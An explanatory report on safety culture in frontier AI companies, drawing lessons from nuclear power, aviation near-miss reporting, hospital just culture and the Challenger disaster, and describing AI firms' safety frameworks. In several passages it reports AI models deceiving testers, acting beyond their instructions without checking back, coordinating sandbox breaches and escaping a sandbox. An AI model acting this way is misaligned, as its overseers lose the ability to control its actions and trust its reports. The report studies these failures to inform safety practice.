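# Safety culture, internal critics and public movements in AI companies

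## What is safety culture, and who can press an AI company to have one?

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and beliefs that determine how an organisation treats danger when no rule or manager forces the choice. The term comes from the nuclear industry, where it spread after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Researchers and critics now apply it to companies that train the most capable general AI models, known as frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Three kinds of pressure can make such a company more careful: the habits and rules of its staff, employees who object from inside or resign, and organised public opinion.

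In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The decision shows that written rules do not settle every case. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) reports that researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which customers want, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described high levels of deception and a model that went beyond its instructions without checking back.

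Frontier AI companies publish policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do when a model has them. Such a policy can require a test and set a pass mark. But it cannot determine how frankly a tester describes a borderline result, whether a manager passes that description up without softening it, or which side has to prove its case as the launch date approaches, those who want to ship or those who want to wait. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". "Quite" suggests a narrow miss, which a company with other habits might have counted as a pass.

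### The nuclear definition

The term "safety culture" comes from a 1986 report on Chernobyl by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of safety experts at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy. People in the industry began using the term before it had a clear definition. The panel's *Safety Culture* (1991), known to specialists as INSAG-4, defines it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that, "as an overriding priority", safety issues at a nuclear plant "receive the attention warranted by their significance". By 2016 the IAEA had replaced the reference to nuclear plants with a broader one to protection and safety. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces the newer wording.

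The panel divided the work between managers and everyone else. Managers build the framework: clear responsibilities, enough people and money, an internal safety unit that reports to senior management, and rewards that do not favour high output at the expense of safety. Individuals bring a questioning attitude, a careful way of working and a readiness to communicate. Before a safety-related task, a worker should ask what could go wrong and what an error would cause. The panel thought good procedures were not enough if staff merely followed them "mechanically". A technician can complete a checklist and still fail to notice something unusual.

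The panel also foresaw that every operator who read its description was likely to answer, "But this is what we do already". Anyone assessing an AI company will meet the same difficulty. Because attitudes are invisible, the panel looked for outward signs of them. In one of its examples, a plant stays shut for safety reasons while staff worry about the delay, and what managers tell those staff shows whether safety really comes first. An AI company's managers are in much the same position when a model launch is postponed.

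The definition fits AI less well in one respect. It requires that an issue get the attention its significance warrants, which assumes that competent people can judge that significance. Reactor engineers in 1991 had decades of operating experience to draw on. When a new AI model deceives its testers in some fraction of trials, specialists may disagree about whether this is a nuisance or an early sign of something grave.

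### Schein's three levels

Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture* (1984) that the core of a culture lies in assumptions below its visible surface. A later book chapter, *The Structure of Culture*, sorts cultural phenomena into three levels by how easily a participant or observer can see them.

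Visible practices, which Schein called artifacts, lie on the surface. They include buildings, documents and the way people behave. At an AI company, they also include safety measures such as those listed in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. OpenAI keeps models under research in sealed-off computing environments called sandboxes. It tests the alignment of models used by its own staff, which means checking that the models behave as their developers intend, and monitors those models closely. It adds safeguards against misuse to models it releases to the public, and it has a process for responding to incidents and disclosing them.

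Stated values come next. For example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had tried to put caution over speed and "prudence over profit".

The deepest level consists of assumptions that members of the organisation have stopped noticing. No company publishes a list of these, so any example has to be partly invented. Suppose that engineers at a company take it for granted that they can always patch a flaw after launch. Nobody there argues for this belief or would think to write it down, yet it makes each borderline test result look tolerable. A newcomer from a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses might find it bizarre.

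Outsiders mostly see the surface of a company's culture, and Schein warned that this sort of evidence is easy to obtain and hard to interpret. The Astra decision, for example, may reflect a real conviction that safety comes first, but it also came a day before AI executives were to meet President Donald Trump in Washington. Beaumont noted that technology companies faced new pressure at the time to answer for how people could abuse their models. OpenAI was also short of computing power that month and had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). An observer cannot tell from the cancelled launch alone how much each of these factors mattered.

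Schein's remedy is to look for conflicts between what an organisation does and what its leaders say they value, then work out what drives the behaviour. *Nuclear Safety Culture*, from nuclearsafety.info, recommends this to the nuclear industry. If a company's leaders praise caution but promote only the people who ship on time, the promotions are a better guide than the praise to what its staff believe.

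### Who holds power over a frontier AI company

Employees can sustain good habits for a while without support from management. But to change a company's course, a person or group usually needs leverage, which depends on what they can withhold.

| Who | What they can withhold | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and board | Approval of plans; the chief executive's job | Directors rely on managers for information, and a dismissal may drive away staff and investors |
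| Investors | Money for chips, data centres and salaries | They want a return, and other investors may take their place |
| Staff who are hard to replace | Their labour and know-how | They tend to leave one at a time, and rivals hire them |
| Customers | Revenue | They judge the product, while much of the danger falls on other people |
| Governments | Permission, contracts, legal protection | Officials also want their country to lead in AI |
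| The public | Votes, custom and goodwill | Large numbers of people are hard to organise and keep organised |

The board has the most formal authority of these groups, but in practice its power depends on the others. When OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back in the job within a week. The directors had the legal right to keep him out, but the company could not function without its employees. Staff who are hard to replace used their power to reverse the board's decision in this case, and nothing guarantees that they will use it in favor of caution.

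A government can influence a company without passing a law. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer because of security concerns, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*.

Often several groups press a company at once, which makes it hard to credit any one of them. At a staff meeting in September 2026, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival companies. According to Siddiqui, the discussion followed resignations, widely shared warnings from former researchers, and disclosures that AI agents had coordinated breaches of their sandboxes. Any of these could have influenced Altman, as could the prospect that a joint pause would also hold back competitors.

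### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard account of how people respond to an organisation in decline is the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Unhappy customers or members can leave ("exit") or stay and press for improvement ("voice").

Economists had tended to trust exit to correct a failing business, because losing customers costs it money and pushes it to improve. Hirschman came to doubt this while studying the Nigerian railways, which had stayed bad despite competition from lorries. Psych Safety's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, a summary of his book, explains that the shippers who cared most about good service, and would have complained most effectively, were the first to switch to road transport. Their departure left the railway with less pressure from complaints, and the lost revenue did not force it to improve because the state covered its losses. Hirschman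 saw a similar pattern in public schools that lost their most demanding parents to private ones.

Easy exit can therefore cause an organisation to lose its critics. It also weakens people's skill at complaining, because they judge voice by what it has achieved and do not discover what it might achieve with practice. Managers may even be glad to see critics go. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, Hirschman observed that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to keep a limited exit open for "those whose voice might be uncomfortable".

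Loyalty is the third term. Labaree (2021) explains in *The Problem of Public Schools in a Liberal Democracy* that attachment makes people slower to leave, which gives the organisation time to correct itself and gives them a reason to stay and fight. A loyal member who would never leave, however, has little to bargain with, so Hirschman thought voice worked best when exit remained possible but was not the first resort.

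The scheme applies easily to AI researchers. A safety specialist who loses faith in one frontier AI company can usually find work at another, or at a non-profit research group. If the most worried people leave first, the remaining colleagues will be less worried on average, and will raise fewer objections to the next borderline test result. But being able to leave easily also gives researchers leverage while they stay, because a manager who ignores them may lose them.

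Employees also differ from railway customers in what they can do when they leave. When a shipper switched to lorries, the railway just lost a customer. A researcher who resigns can explain the reasons in public, which makes leaving a form of voice. A group that resigns can also found a competitor, as Amodei and several colleagues did when they left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. The new company talked more about safety in its charter, and it also added to the competition OpenAI faced.

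Hirschman's scheme works less well for customers of AI companies. His shippers suffered from the poor service themselves. Someone who buys a capable AI model may be happy with it, and so have no particular reason to leave or complain, even though the risk of a cyberattack or a loss of control falls on people who didn't buy it.

### Kinds of critic and kinds of outside pressure

An internal critic is an employee who thinks the company's course is dangerous and says so, whether in a meeting or in public. A whistleblower discloses wrongdoing or danger at work to someone able to act on it, such as a regulator, a board member or a journalist. One person can be both, but an engineer who argues against a launch in front of colleagues is not necessarily a whistleblower, and an accountant who reports fraud to the authorities may have no opinion about AI. Legal protection generally depends on what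 a person disclosed and to whom, so a critic who sincerely believes the company is heading for disaster may not be protected.

The researchers who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra fit neither description neatly. The testing was meant to find faults. In a company with a strong safety culture, much criticism is routine in this way and takes no courage to offer.

Expert lobbying and mass movements put pressure on a company from outside in different ways. Lobbying needs only a few people, if they have knowledge or access that officials and executives value. A scientist who briefs a legislator on a draft bill is lobbying in this sense, even if no company pays for the trip. A mass movement is sustained, organised action by large numbers of ordinary people, who can use votes, boycotts and disruption. Experts are better able to argue over the wording of a testing requirement, while a crowd is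 better able to make politicians fear losing their seats. Lobbyists and movements often depend on each other, but they can also quarrel, for instance when lobbyists accept a compromise that marchers regard as a surrender.

### The race and the size of the danger

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argue that AI companies need common safety standards so that the more cautious ones do not fall behind, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese news report on their joint post. Amodei wrote that if careful developers decline to build the technology, they may leave it to authoritarian powers.

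Both companies have nevertheless temporarily slowed down on their own. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In November, Lotz (2026) reported a delay at Anthropic in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to 凤凰网, the company had put off pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, by six weeks. A delay of weeks only modestly tests the companies' argument, because they fear falling behind permanently.

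Experts disagree widely about how large the danger is. Some think people could lose control of advanced AI altogether, others worry mainly about misuse by criminals and governments, and others think both fears are overblown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea of a fixed probability of disaster and argues that the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model that looks wrong. This view is convenient for the head of an AI company, because it allows that a careful company could build AI safely. Safety culture also has the most to offer if this view is right. People who think no company can build such systems safely will put more hope in movements that could stop the work, while people who fear only misuse still need employees who will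 report a missing safeguard. Who should press these companies, and how, therefore matters to everyone except those who think the danger is negligible.

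## What have aviation, nuclear power and hospitals learned about building a safety culture?

Since the 1970s, airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals have tried to turn a careful attitude into routine practices. They collect reports of near misses, set rules on which mistakes deserve punishment, let junior staff stop a job, hold reviews that avoid blame and invite inspectors from other organisations in their industry. Some of these practices have a good record, but others spread through most of an industry before anyone had shown that they worked.

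### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through luck or because someone caught the problem in time. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline told its own pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

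The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a safety reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to be wary of it because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. The agency therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes an incident on a form and sends it to NASA. The sender's name appears only on a strip, which NASA stamps and returns without keeping a copy. Analysts then delete any other identifying details and look for hazards. If they find one, they alert whoever has the authority to fix it.

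People who report get some protection from penalties. If a pilot sends NASA a report of a violation within ten days and the FAA learns of the violation from another source, the FAA can still record it but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) limits this protection to inadvertent violations that did not involve a crime or an accident and did not reveal a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

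NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. Analysts have sent out over 8,150 alerts. The reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential conversation during critical stages of a flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented. The agency also doesn't check whether the reports are true, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. The database reveals hazards well but is a poor measure of how common they are.

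Suppose an airline has 100 near misses in a year and its staff report 10% of them, so managers receive 10 reports. The airline then fixes some hazards and persuades staff that reporting is safe. The next year it has 50 near misses and staff report 60% of them, so managers receive 30 reports. Reports have tripled even though near misses have halved. A manager who earns a bonus for a low number of reports would think the second year was much worse, and might well discourage the reporting that helped make it safer.

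The number of safety reports depends on both how many near misses occur and what share of them people report, so a count alone cannot show which has changed. The Air Charter Safety Foundation collects reports from US charter operators. Monthly reports from its 292 participating members fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that winter weather and holiday traffic had raised the January figure and that safety may have improved, but also that members may have been reporting less. To distinguish between these explanations, an organisation needs a measure that does not depend on people's willingness to report.

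On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River beside Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard in the worst US air accident in more than two decades. Between October 2021 and December 2024, aircraft-position data recorded 15,214 close calls between helicopters and airliners near the airport, or about 4,700 a year (Michigan Public, 2025). Over roughly the same years, pilots filed only about 18 reports a year of such close calls through the main airline reporting programme, according to the accident analysis that National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) chair Jennifer Homendy presented to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

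The contrast overstates how much pilots left unreported. The count of 390 includes aircraft almost a nautical mile apart, a distance that may not alarm anyone. In only 85 of the encounters, or about 26 a year, did the aircraft come within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically of each other. The 18 reports are much closer to that figure.

The larger failure was that the FAA did not act on the warnings it received. After a near miss in 2013 in almost the same spot, a working group of the airport's controllers proposed moving or closing the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport, but the FAA did neither. The group also asked the agency to mark the danger areas on pilots' charts as "hotspots", and it refused because that term applied to movement on the ground. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) concludes that the FAA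 had data on repeated close encounters and did not act in time. Even years of honest reports can fail to prevent accidents if no one with authority has to respond to them.

### Just culture and reviews without blame

In a just culture, people can report honest mistakes without punishment, but the organisation still punishes recklessness. *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), a European aviation law, protects staff from punishment for actions "commensurate with their experience and training" but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

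Hospitals often sort unsafe acts into three kinds. A nurse who misreads a label while exhausted has made an honest error and needs support and perhaps a clearer label. A nurse who skips a double-check because the ward always skips it has shown at-risk behaviour. She needs coaching, and the hospital needs to find out why the ward skips the check. A nurse who knowingly takes a serious and unjustified risk is reckless and may face discipline.

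People disagree about how to classify unsafe care. Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, showed short films of it to 449 people in Spain, including health workers, managers, patient representatives and journalists. Participants chose among three categories, and their choices matched the researchers' in 48.4% of cases, compared with about a third expected from random guessing. Agreement was higher for recklessness, at 67.4%. The reference answers were only the researchers' consensus, so a mismatch does not prove that a participant was wrong. But these results would not reassure a nurse who is deciding whether to admit a mistake and wants to know how her manager will classify it. None of the films showed a patient dying, and a death would probably make judgments harsher.

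A hospital's promise also does not bind a prosecutor. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, gave a patient the wrong drug in 2017 and reported the error. The patient died, and in 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide. Paradiso (2022) writes in *Rebuilding trust in just culture* that nurses feared being blamed for faults in the system even before the verdict, and that hospital leaders now have to restore lost trust.

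Adopting a just culture policy seems to be much easier than changing how people behave. Of the 270 US hospitals that responded to a survey, 211 had adopted just culture (Physician's Weekly, 2018). *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety* (Edwards, 2018) found no improvement in how punitive staff thought their hospitals were, and no link between adoption and quality ratings. A survey like this cannot rule out a benefit in hospitals that took the idea seriously, because a hospital could count as an adopter after doing little more than issuing a document. Europe's airlines and regulators have had a similar experience. When the European Commission reviewed its aviation law after five years, it found more reports, of better quality, but continuing difficulty with the just culture provisions.

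Meetings that review incidents without blame apply the same idea. For *How effectively has a Just Culture been adopted?*, Tasker, Jones and Brake (2023) observed five meetings in which staff at a hospital trust in the English Midlands reviewed incidents and deaths. The chair usually began by explaining that the aim was to understand events and improve care. Speakers left out the names of the staff involved and looked for causes in the organisation. At the more senior meetings, a lead investigator presented findings.

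These meetings seem to have been fair, yet junior doctors at the same trust were afraid of them. No doctor below consultant, the senior grade, attended the trust-level meetings that the researchers watched. Four interviewees brought up Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a junior doctor whom an English court had convicted of manslaughter after a child's death. Most staff learned the results of reviews through emailed minutes, newsletters and reports, and two were convinced that the reviews led to nothing. Tasker and colleagues interviewed only 20 people, so the study cannot show how common such fears are. It does suggest that letting people watch the process would be an easy way to reduce their fear of it.

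### Stopping work and inspecting one another

The Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore gave intensive-care nurses the power to stop a doctor who broke infection-control rules while inserting a catheter into a large vein. Berenholtz (2004) describes four other changes: the hospital trained staff, put the supplies on a single cart, introduced a checklist, and had someone ask every day whether each catheter could come out.

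A programme in Michigan then took a similar package to 103 intensive care units. Within three months, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero, and the average fell from 7.7 to 2.3, as MDedge reported. With the checklist, a nurse did not have to win a medical argument with a surgeon, because both could see that the surgeon had not washed or had left out a sterile drape. The power to stop work is less useful without an agreed standard, and nurses can lose it altogether if the first one to use it suffers for it.

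In a peer inspection, experienced people from other sites watch the work and list its weaknesses. US nuclear operators do this for one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The inspectors know where people in their trade cut corners, and staff may talk to them more freely than to a regulator. But the inspectors may also share the trade's blind spots, and if their findings stay confidential, the public cannot check whether anyone acted on them.

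Inspection can also fail because managers treat each finding as a separate fault. A retired air traffic specialist who inspected Reagan National for nine months told the tower's manager about possible conflicts with the helicopter routes. The NTSB investigators found that the FAA had not recognised the results of such inspections as symptoms of a wider problem, too much traffic for the airport's controllers to handle comfortably.

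### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people slowly come to see a breach of the rules as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong. Her example, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that should have sealed a joint in one of the booster rockets.

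Engineers had known about the problem for years. After a flight in 1981, they found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, damage the design did not allow for. They investigated, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and judged the risk acceptable. They found more damage after later flights. Each time, the engineers extended their analysis to cover it, NASA approved the result through its normal process, and the next safe flight seemed to confirm their analysis.

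The forecast for the Challenger launch was unusually cold. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest at which a shuttle had flown. That flight had the worst gas leak past a seal. NASA managers replied that gas had also leaked on a warm day, so the data did not establish that cold was the cause. The engineers could not prove that the seals would fail. Thiokol's managers talked among themselves, one of them told the head of engineering to put on his "management hat", and the company withdrew its objection.

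Vaughan found that the managers who approved the Challenger launch had mostly followed the rules, contrary to the familiar account that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. They worked in a culture that had accepted damaged seals and expected anyone who objected to have quantitative evidence. Some readers think this explanation lets the managers off too lightly, since the engineers who understood the booster joint best had told them not to launch. On either view, the engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, although NASA's contractors ordinarily had to show that a launch was safe.

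The controllers at Reagan National drifted in a similar way. To keep traffic moving, they relied on helicopter pilots to see and avoid airliners. The rules required a pilot to spot the other aircraft before accepting that responsibility, but an Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes replied before he had found an aircraft, if he knew it was far away. Staff had a phrase for coping with the volume of traffic, "make it work". In 2023 the tower stopped requiring supervisors to log when and why they assigned both helicopters and airliners to one controller. Homendy reports that one controller was handling both on the night of the collision, although enough staff were on duty to divide the work.

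### Can a well-run organisation avoid disaster?

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that did dangerous work with surprisingly few accidents, among them aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. The organisational scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later set out five principles of such "high-reliability organisations" in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001):

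- Preoccupation with failure. Staff treat a close call as a sign that the system is weak, even though it ended well.
- Reluctance to simplify. They distrust labels that make a new problem look like an old one. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA had come to treat damage from falling foam as a maintenance matter.
- Sensitivity to operations. Managers keep track of what is actually happening on the flight deck or in the control room, which may differ from the plan.
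- Commitment to resilience. The organisation assumes that errors will get through, and trains people to contain them.
- Deference to expertise. In an emergency, the decision passes to the person who knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank.

This research started with organisations that had already succeeded. It describes their habits well, but it cannot show that a mediocre organisation would become reliable by adopting those habits, or rule out that other organisations had the same habits and still had disasters.

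The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a bleaker conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled are prone to disaster however well people run them. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to sort out unexpected problems. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, so he thought small faults would sooner or later combine to cause a serious accident.

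Perrow thought management could not solve this, because the two properties need opposite remedies. Complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires them to follow central orders exactly and at once. The Berkeley researchers replied that carrier crews manage both, following a strict hierarchy in routine periods and deferring to whoever has the relevant skill when things get busy. Perrow advised giving up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

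The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In the archives he found a long series of close calls, some of which the safety measures themselves had caused. Until then, the absence of any accidental nuclear explosion had seemed to support the more optimistic theory. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them.

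Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. The dispute is hard to settle because both theories allow long periods without a disaster, and both accept that careful organisations have fewer accidents than careless ones. They differ over whether the remaining risk can become acceptably small. Halving a hospital's catheter infections is worthwhile whichever theory is right, but the answer matters a great deal for a technology with which a single accident might be intolerable.

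### What the measurements support

Researchers usually measure safety culture by surveying staff about how seriously their organisation takes safety, a measure called safety climate. A 2009 meta-analysis of 90 workplace safety studies by Michael Christian and colleagues found that groups of workers who shared a good opinion of safety at their workplace tended to have fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of about -0.39. The correlation was much weaker for individual workers' opinions, at about -0.14.

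A 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues examined whether a poor safety climate comes before injuries or after them. Injuries predicted a later drop in safety climate somewhat better (a correlation of about -0.29) than a poor climate predicted later injuries (about -0.24). Part of the link therefore exists because people think less of their employer's safety after seeing a colleague hurt. Workers' views of management's commitment to safety were the most reliable predictor of injuries. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* notes that hospitals with higher safety-culture scores tend to have fewer harmful events. That correlation calls for the same caution, because good funding might explain both.

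Recorded error rates can mislead. In a study published in 1996, Amy Edmondson, now at Harvard Business School, compared eight hospital teams and expected the better-run ones to make fewer drug errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. A researcher who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then observed the teams, and found that staff in some discussed mistakes openly while staff in others hid them for fear of trouble. Edmondson concluded that the well-led teams were probably reporting more of their errors rather than making more. With only eight teams, the study offers a strong hint at most, but it shows the same effect as the reporting example in real hospital wards.

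Few studies of safety programmes have a comparison group, and without one researchers can't tell whether a programme changed anything. Eric Thomas and colleagues published a randomised trial in 2005 in which executives visited some of a hospital's 23 clinical units to talk with staff about safety. Afterwards, the safety climate in those units was not significantly better than in the others. Nurses who had attended a visit gave higher scores than nurses in the comparison units, but keener nurses may have been more likely to attend.

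*From blame to learning* (Badran, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in Cairo that trained 70 head nurses in just culture and surveyed 400 staff nurses before and after. The staff nurses said they stayed silent less and reported more errors after the training. The study had no comparison group and relied on questionnaires, so the nurses may partly have given the answers their newly trained managers hoped for. *Leadership and Organizational Responses After Patient Safety Incidents*, a 2026 systematic review, found no study that tracked how often staff actually reported incidents or near misses after leaders changed how they responded to them.

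The Michigan catheter programme has the most impressive numbers, and an infection is harder to hide than an error. *Hand washing, barrier protection, and other procedures can reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*, a US government summary, reports a 66% reduction. But every unit received the whole package, so the results cannot show how much the nurses' power to stop a doctor contributed. Michigan's patients later became more likely to survive a hospital stay, but Peter Pronovost, who led the programme, told Infection Control Today that the findings could not definitively show the programme was the cause. When English hospitals tried to repeat the success, infections fell there too, even in units that had not yet started. Julian Bion and colleagues, who reported the English results in 2013, thought the fall was probably part of a wider trend.

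The evidence is therefore better for specific procedures aimed at a countable harm than for general campaigns to improve attitudes. Good attitudes may still be the reason staff follow a procedure when nobody is looking, but no one has measured this effect well.

### Does any of this transfer to AI?

The researcher David Manheim argues in *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) that AI companies need a safety culture because other safeguards depend on it. An audit or technical standard becomes a box-ticking exercise when staff do not care about the result, much as some carmakers cheated on emissions tests. When staff do care, an audit helps them find problems. A shared norm of caution also makes a reckless company easier to spot.

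Manheim admits that a safety culture is hard to build in AI, partly because people in the field disagree about what the dangers are. Pilots may die from their own mistakes, whereas many of the harms from AI lie in the future or fall on strangers. Many AI researchers come from universities, where few people have had to think of their work as dangerous, or from start-ups that prize speed. Older industries maintain their safety cultures through checklists and drills, which suit known dangers. For AI, Manheim instead suggests exercises that look for failures in advance, such as red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

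Sceptics think these difficulties leave AI companies with little to borrow from other industries. The Michigan checklist worked because doctors already knew which precautions prevent infection, and a hospital unit could see within months whether its infection rate had fallen. No one has a comparable list of precautions that stop a capable model from deceiving its developers, and a serious failure might show up late or only once. If a company copies the procedures anyway, its staff will fill in forms they believe are useless. They will learn that safety rules are for show and start skipping them under pressure, which is how deviance becomes normal.

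This objection is strongest against checklists and much weaker against near-miss reporting, which exists to find dangers that nobody has listed yet. Feedback is also not always slow. When an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox in 2026, the company could study the near miss straight away. The objection applies to authority to stop work less than to checklists but more than to near-miss reporting. A nurse could point to the checklist, but an engineer who is uneasy about a model may have only a bad feeling and inconclusive data, as the Thiokol engineers did. A company cannot write a rule for every such case, but it can decide beforehand that the people who want to launch must make the case for safety.

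AI companies have an advantage over the airlines of the 1970s because they can record what their models do, and so count near misses without waiting for an employee to report them. FAA software similarly flagged 874 potentially risky events in the area around Reagan National over three years, but the agency's reviewers were mostly checking whether anyone had broken a rule. According to Homendy, they did not classify any of the events as a near collision.

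## What have AI companies built, and does it hold under commercial pressure?

By the end of 2025, twelve AI companies had published frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies on dangerous AI abilities. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for such abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. Most of the twelve wrote theirs after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies promised to write one. Some companies have set up committees to apply the rules. Four episodes between April 2025 and September 2026 strained these arrangements.

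The frameworks share a basic design. The company names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, the company must add protections before going further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts nine frameworks with thresholds of this kind, nine with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development.

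### From training to release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for a model's abilities in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. If a model has a "High" ability, the framework requires safeguards that reduce the risk enough before OpenAI releases it. A model with a "Critical" ability also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

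At OpenAI, staff who test a model write one report on its abilities and another on the planned safeguards. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, which recommends what to do. Top management accepts or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

Anthropic divides the work differently from OpenAI. The table compares OpenAI's steps with Anthropic's policy as of May 2025, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

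| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Staff report on abilities and safeguards | Staff report on abilities and safeguards |
| Advice | Safety Advisory Group | Comments from staff and outside experts; no standing committee |
| Decision | Top management | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Oversight | A board committee reviews decisions; the board can reverse them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the reports |

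At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who decide on a release must also fund the next model. OpenAI's managers can make that decision without the Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is a senior employee whose duties include approving training and release decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer is meant to make those decisions or challenge them.

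Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an unusual attempt to give some power to people who do not profit from a launch. Its members hold no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Before releasing a model, Anthropic sends the Trust its decision and the evidence behind it, but the policy gives the Trust no veto. A trustee who thought a model was dangerous would have to work through the directors, and the model could easily launch before they acted. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's directors had more direct power than the trustees when they dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days.

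OpenAI used these steps when it released GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had a Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached the Critical level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). By then, the company had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and delayed parts of its release. It judged the new safeguards sufficient and released Astra, at first limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

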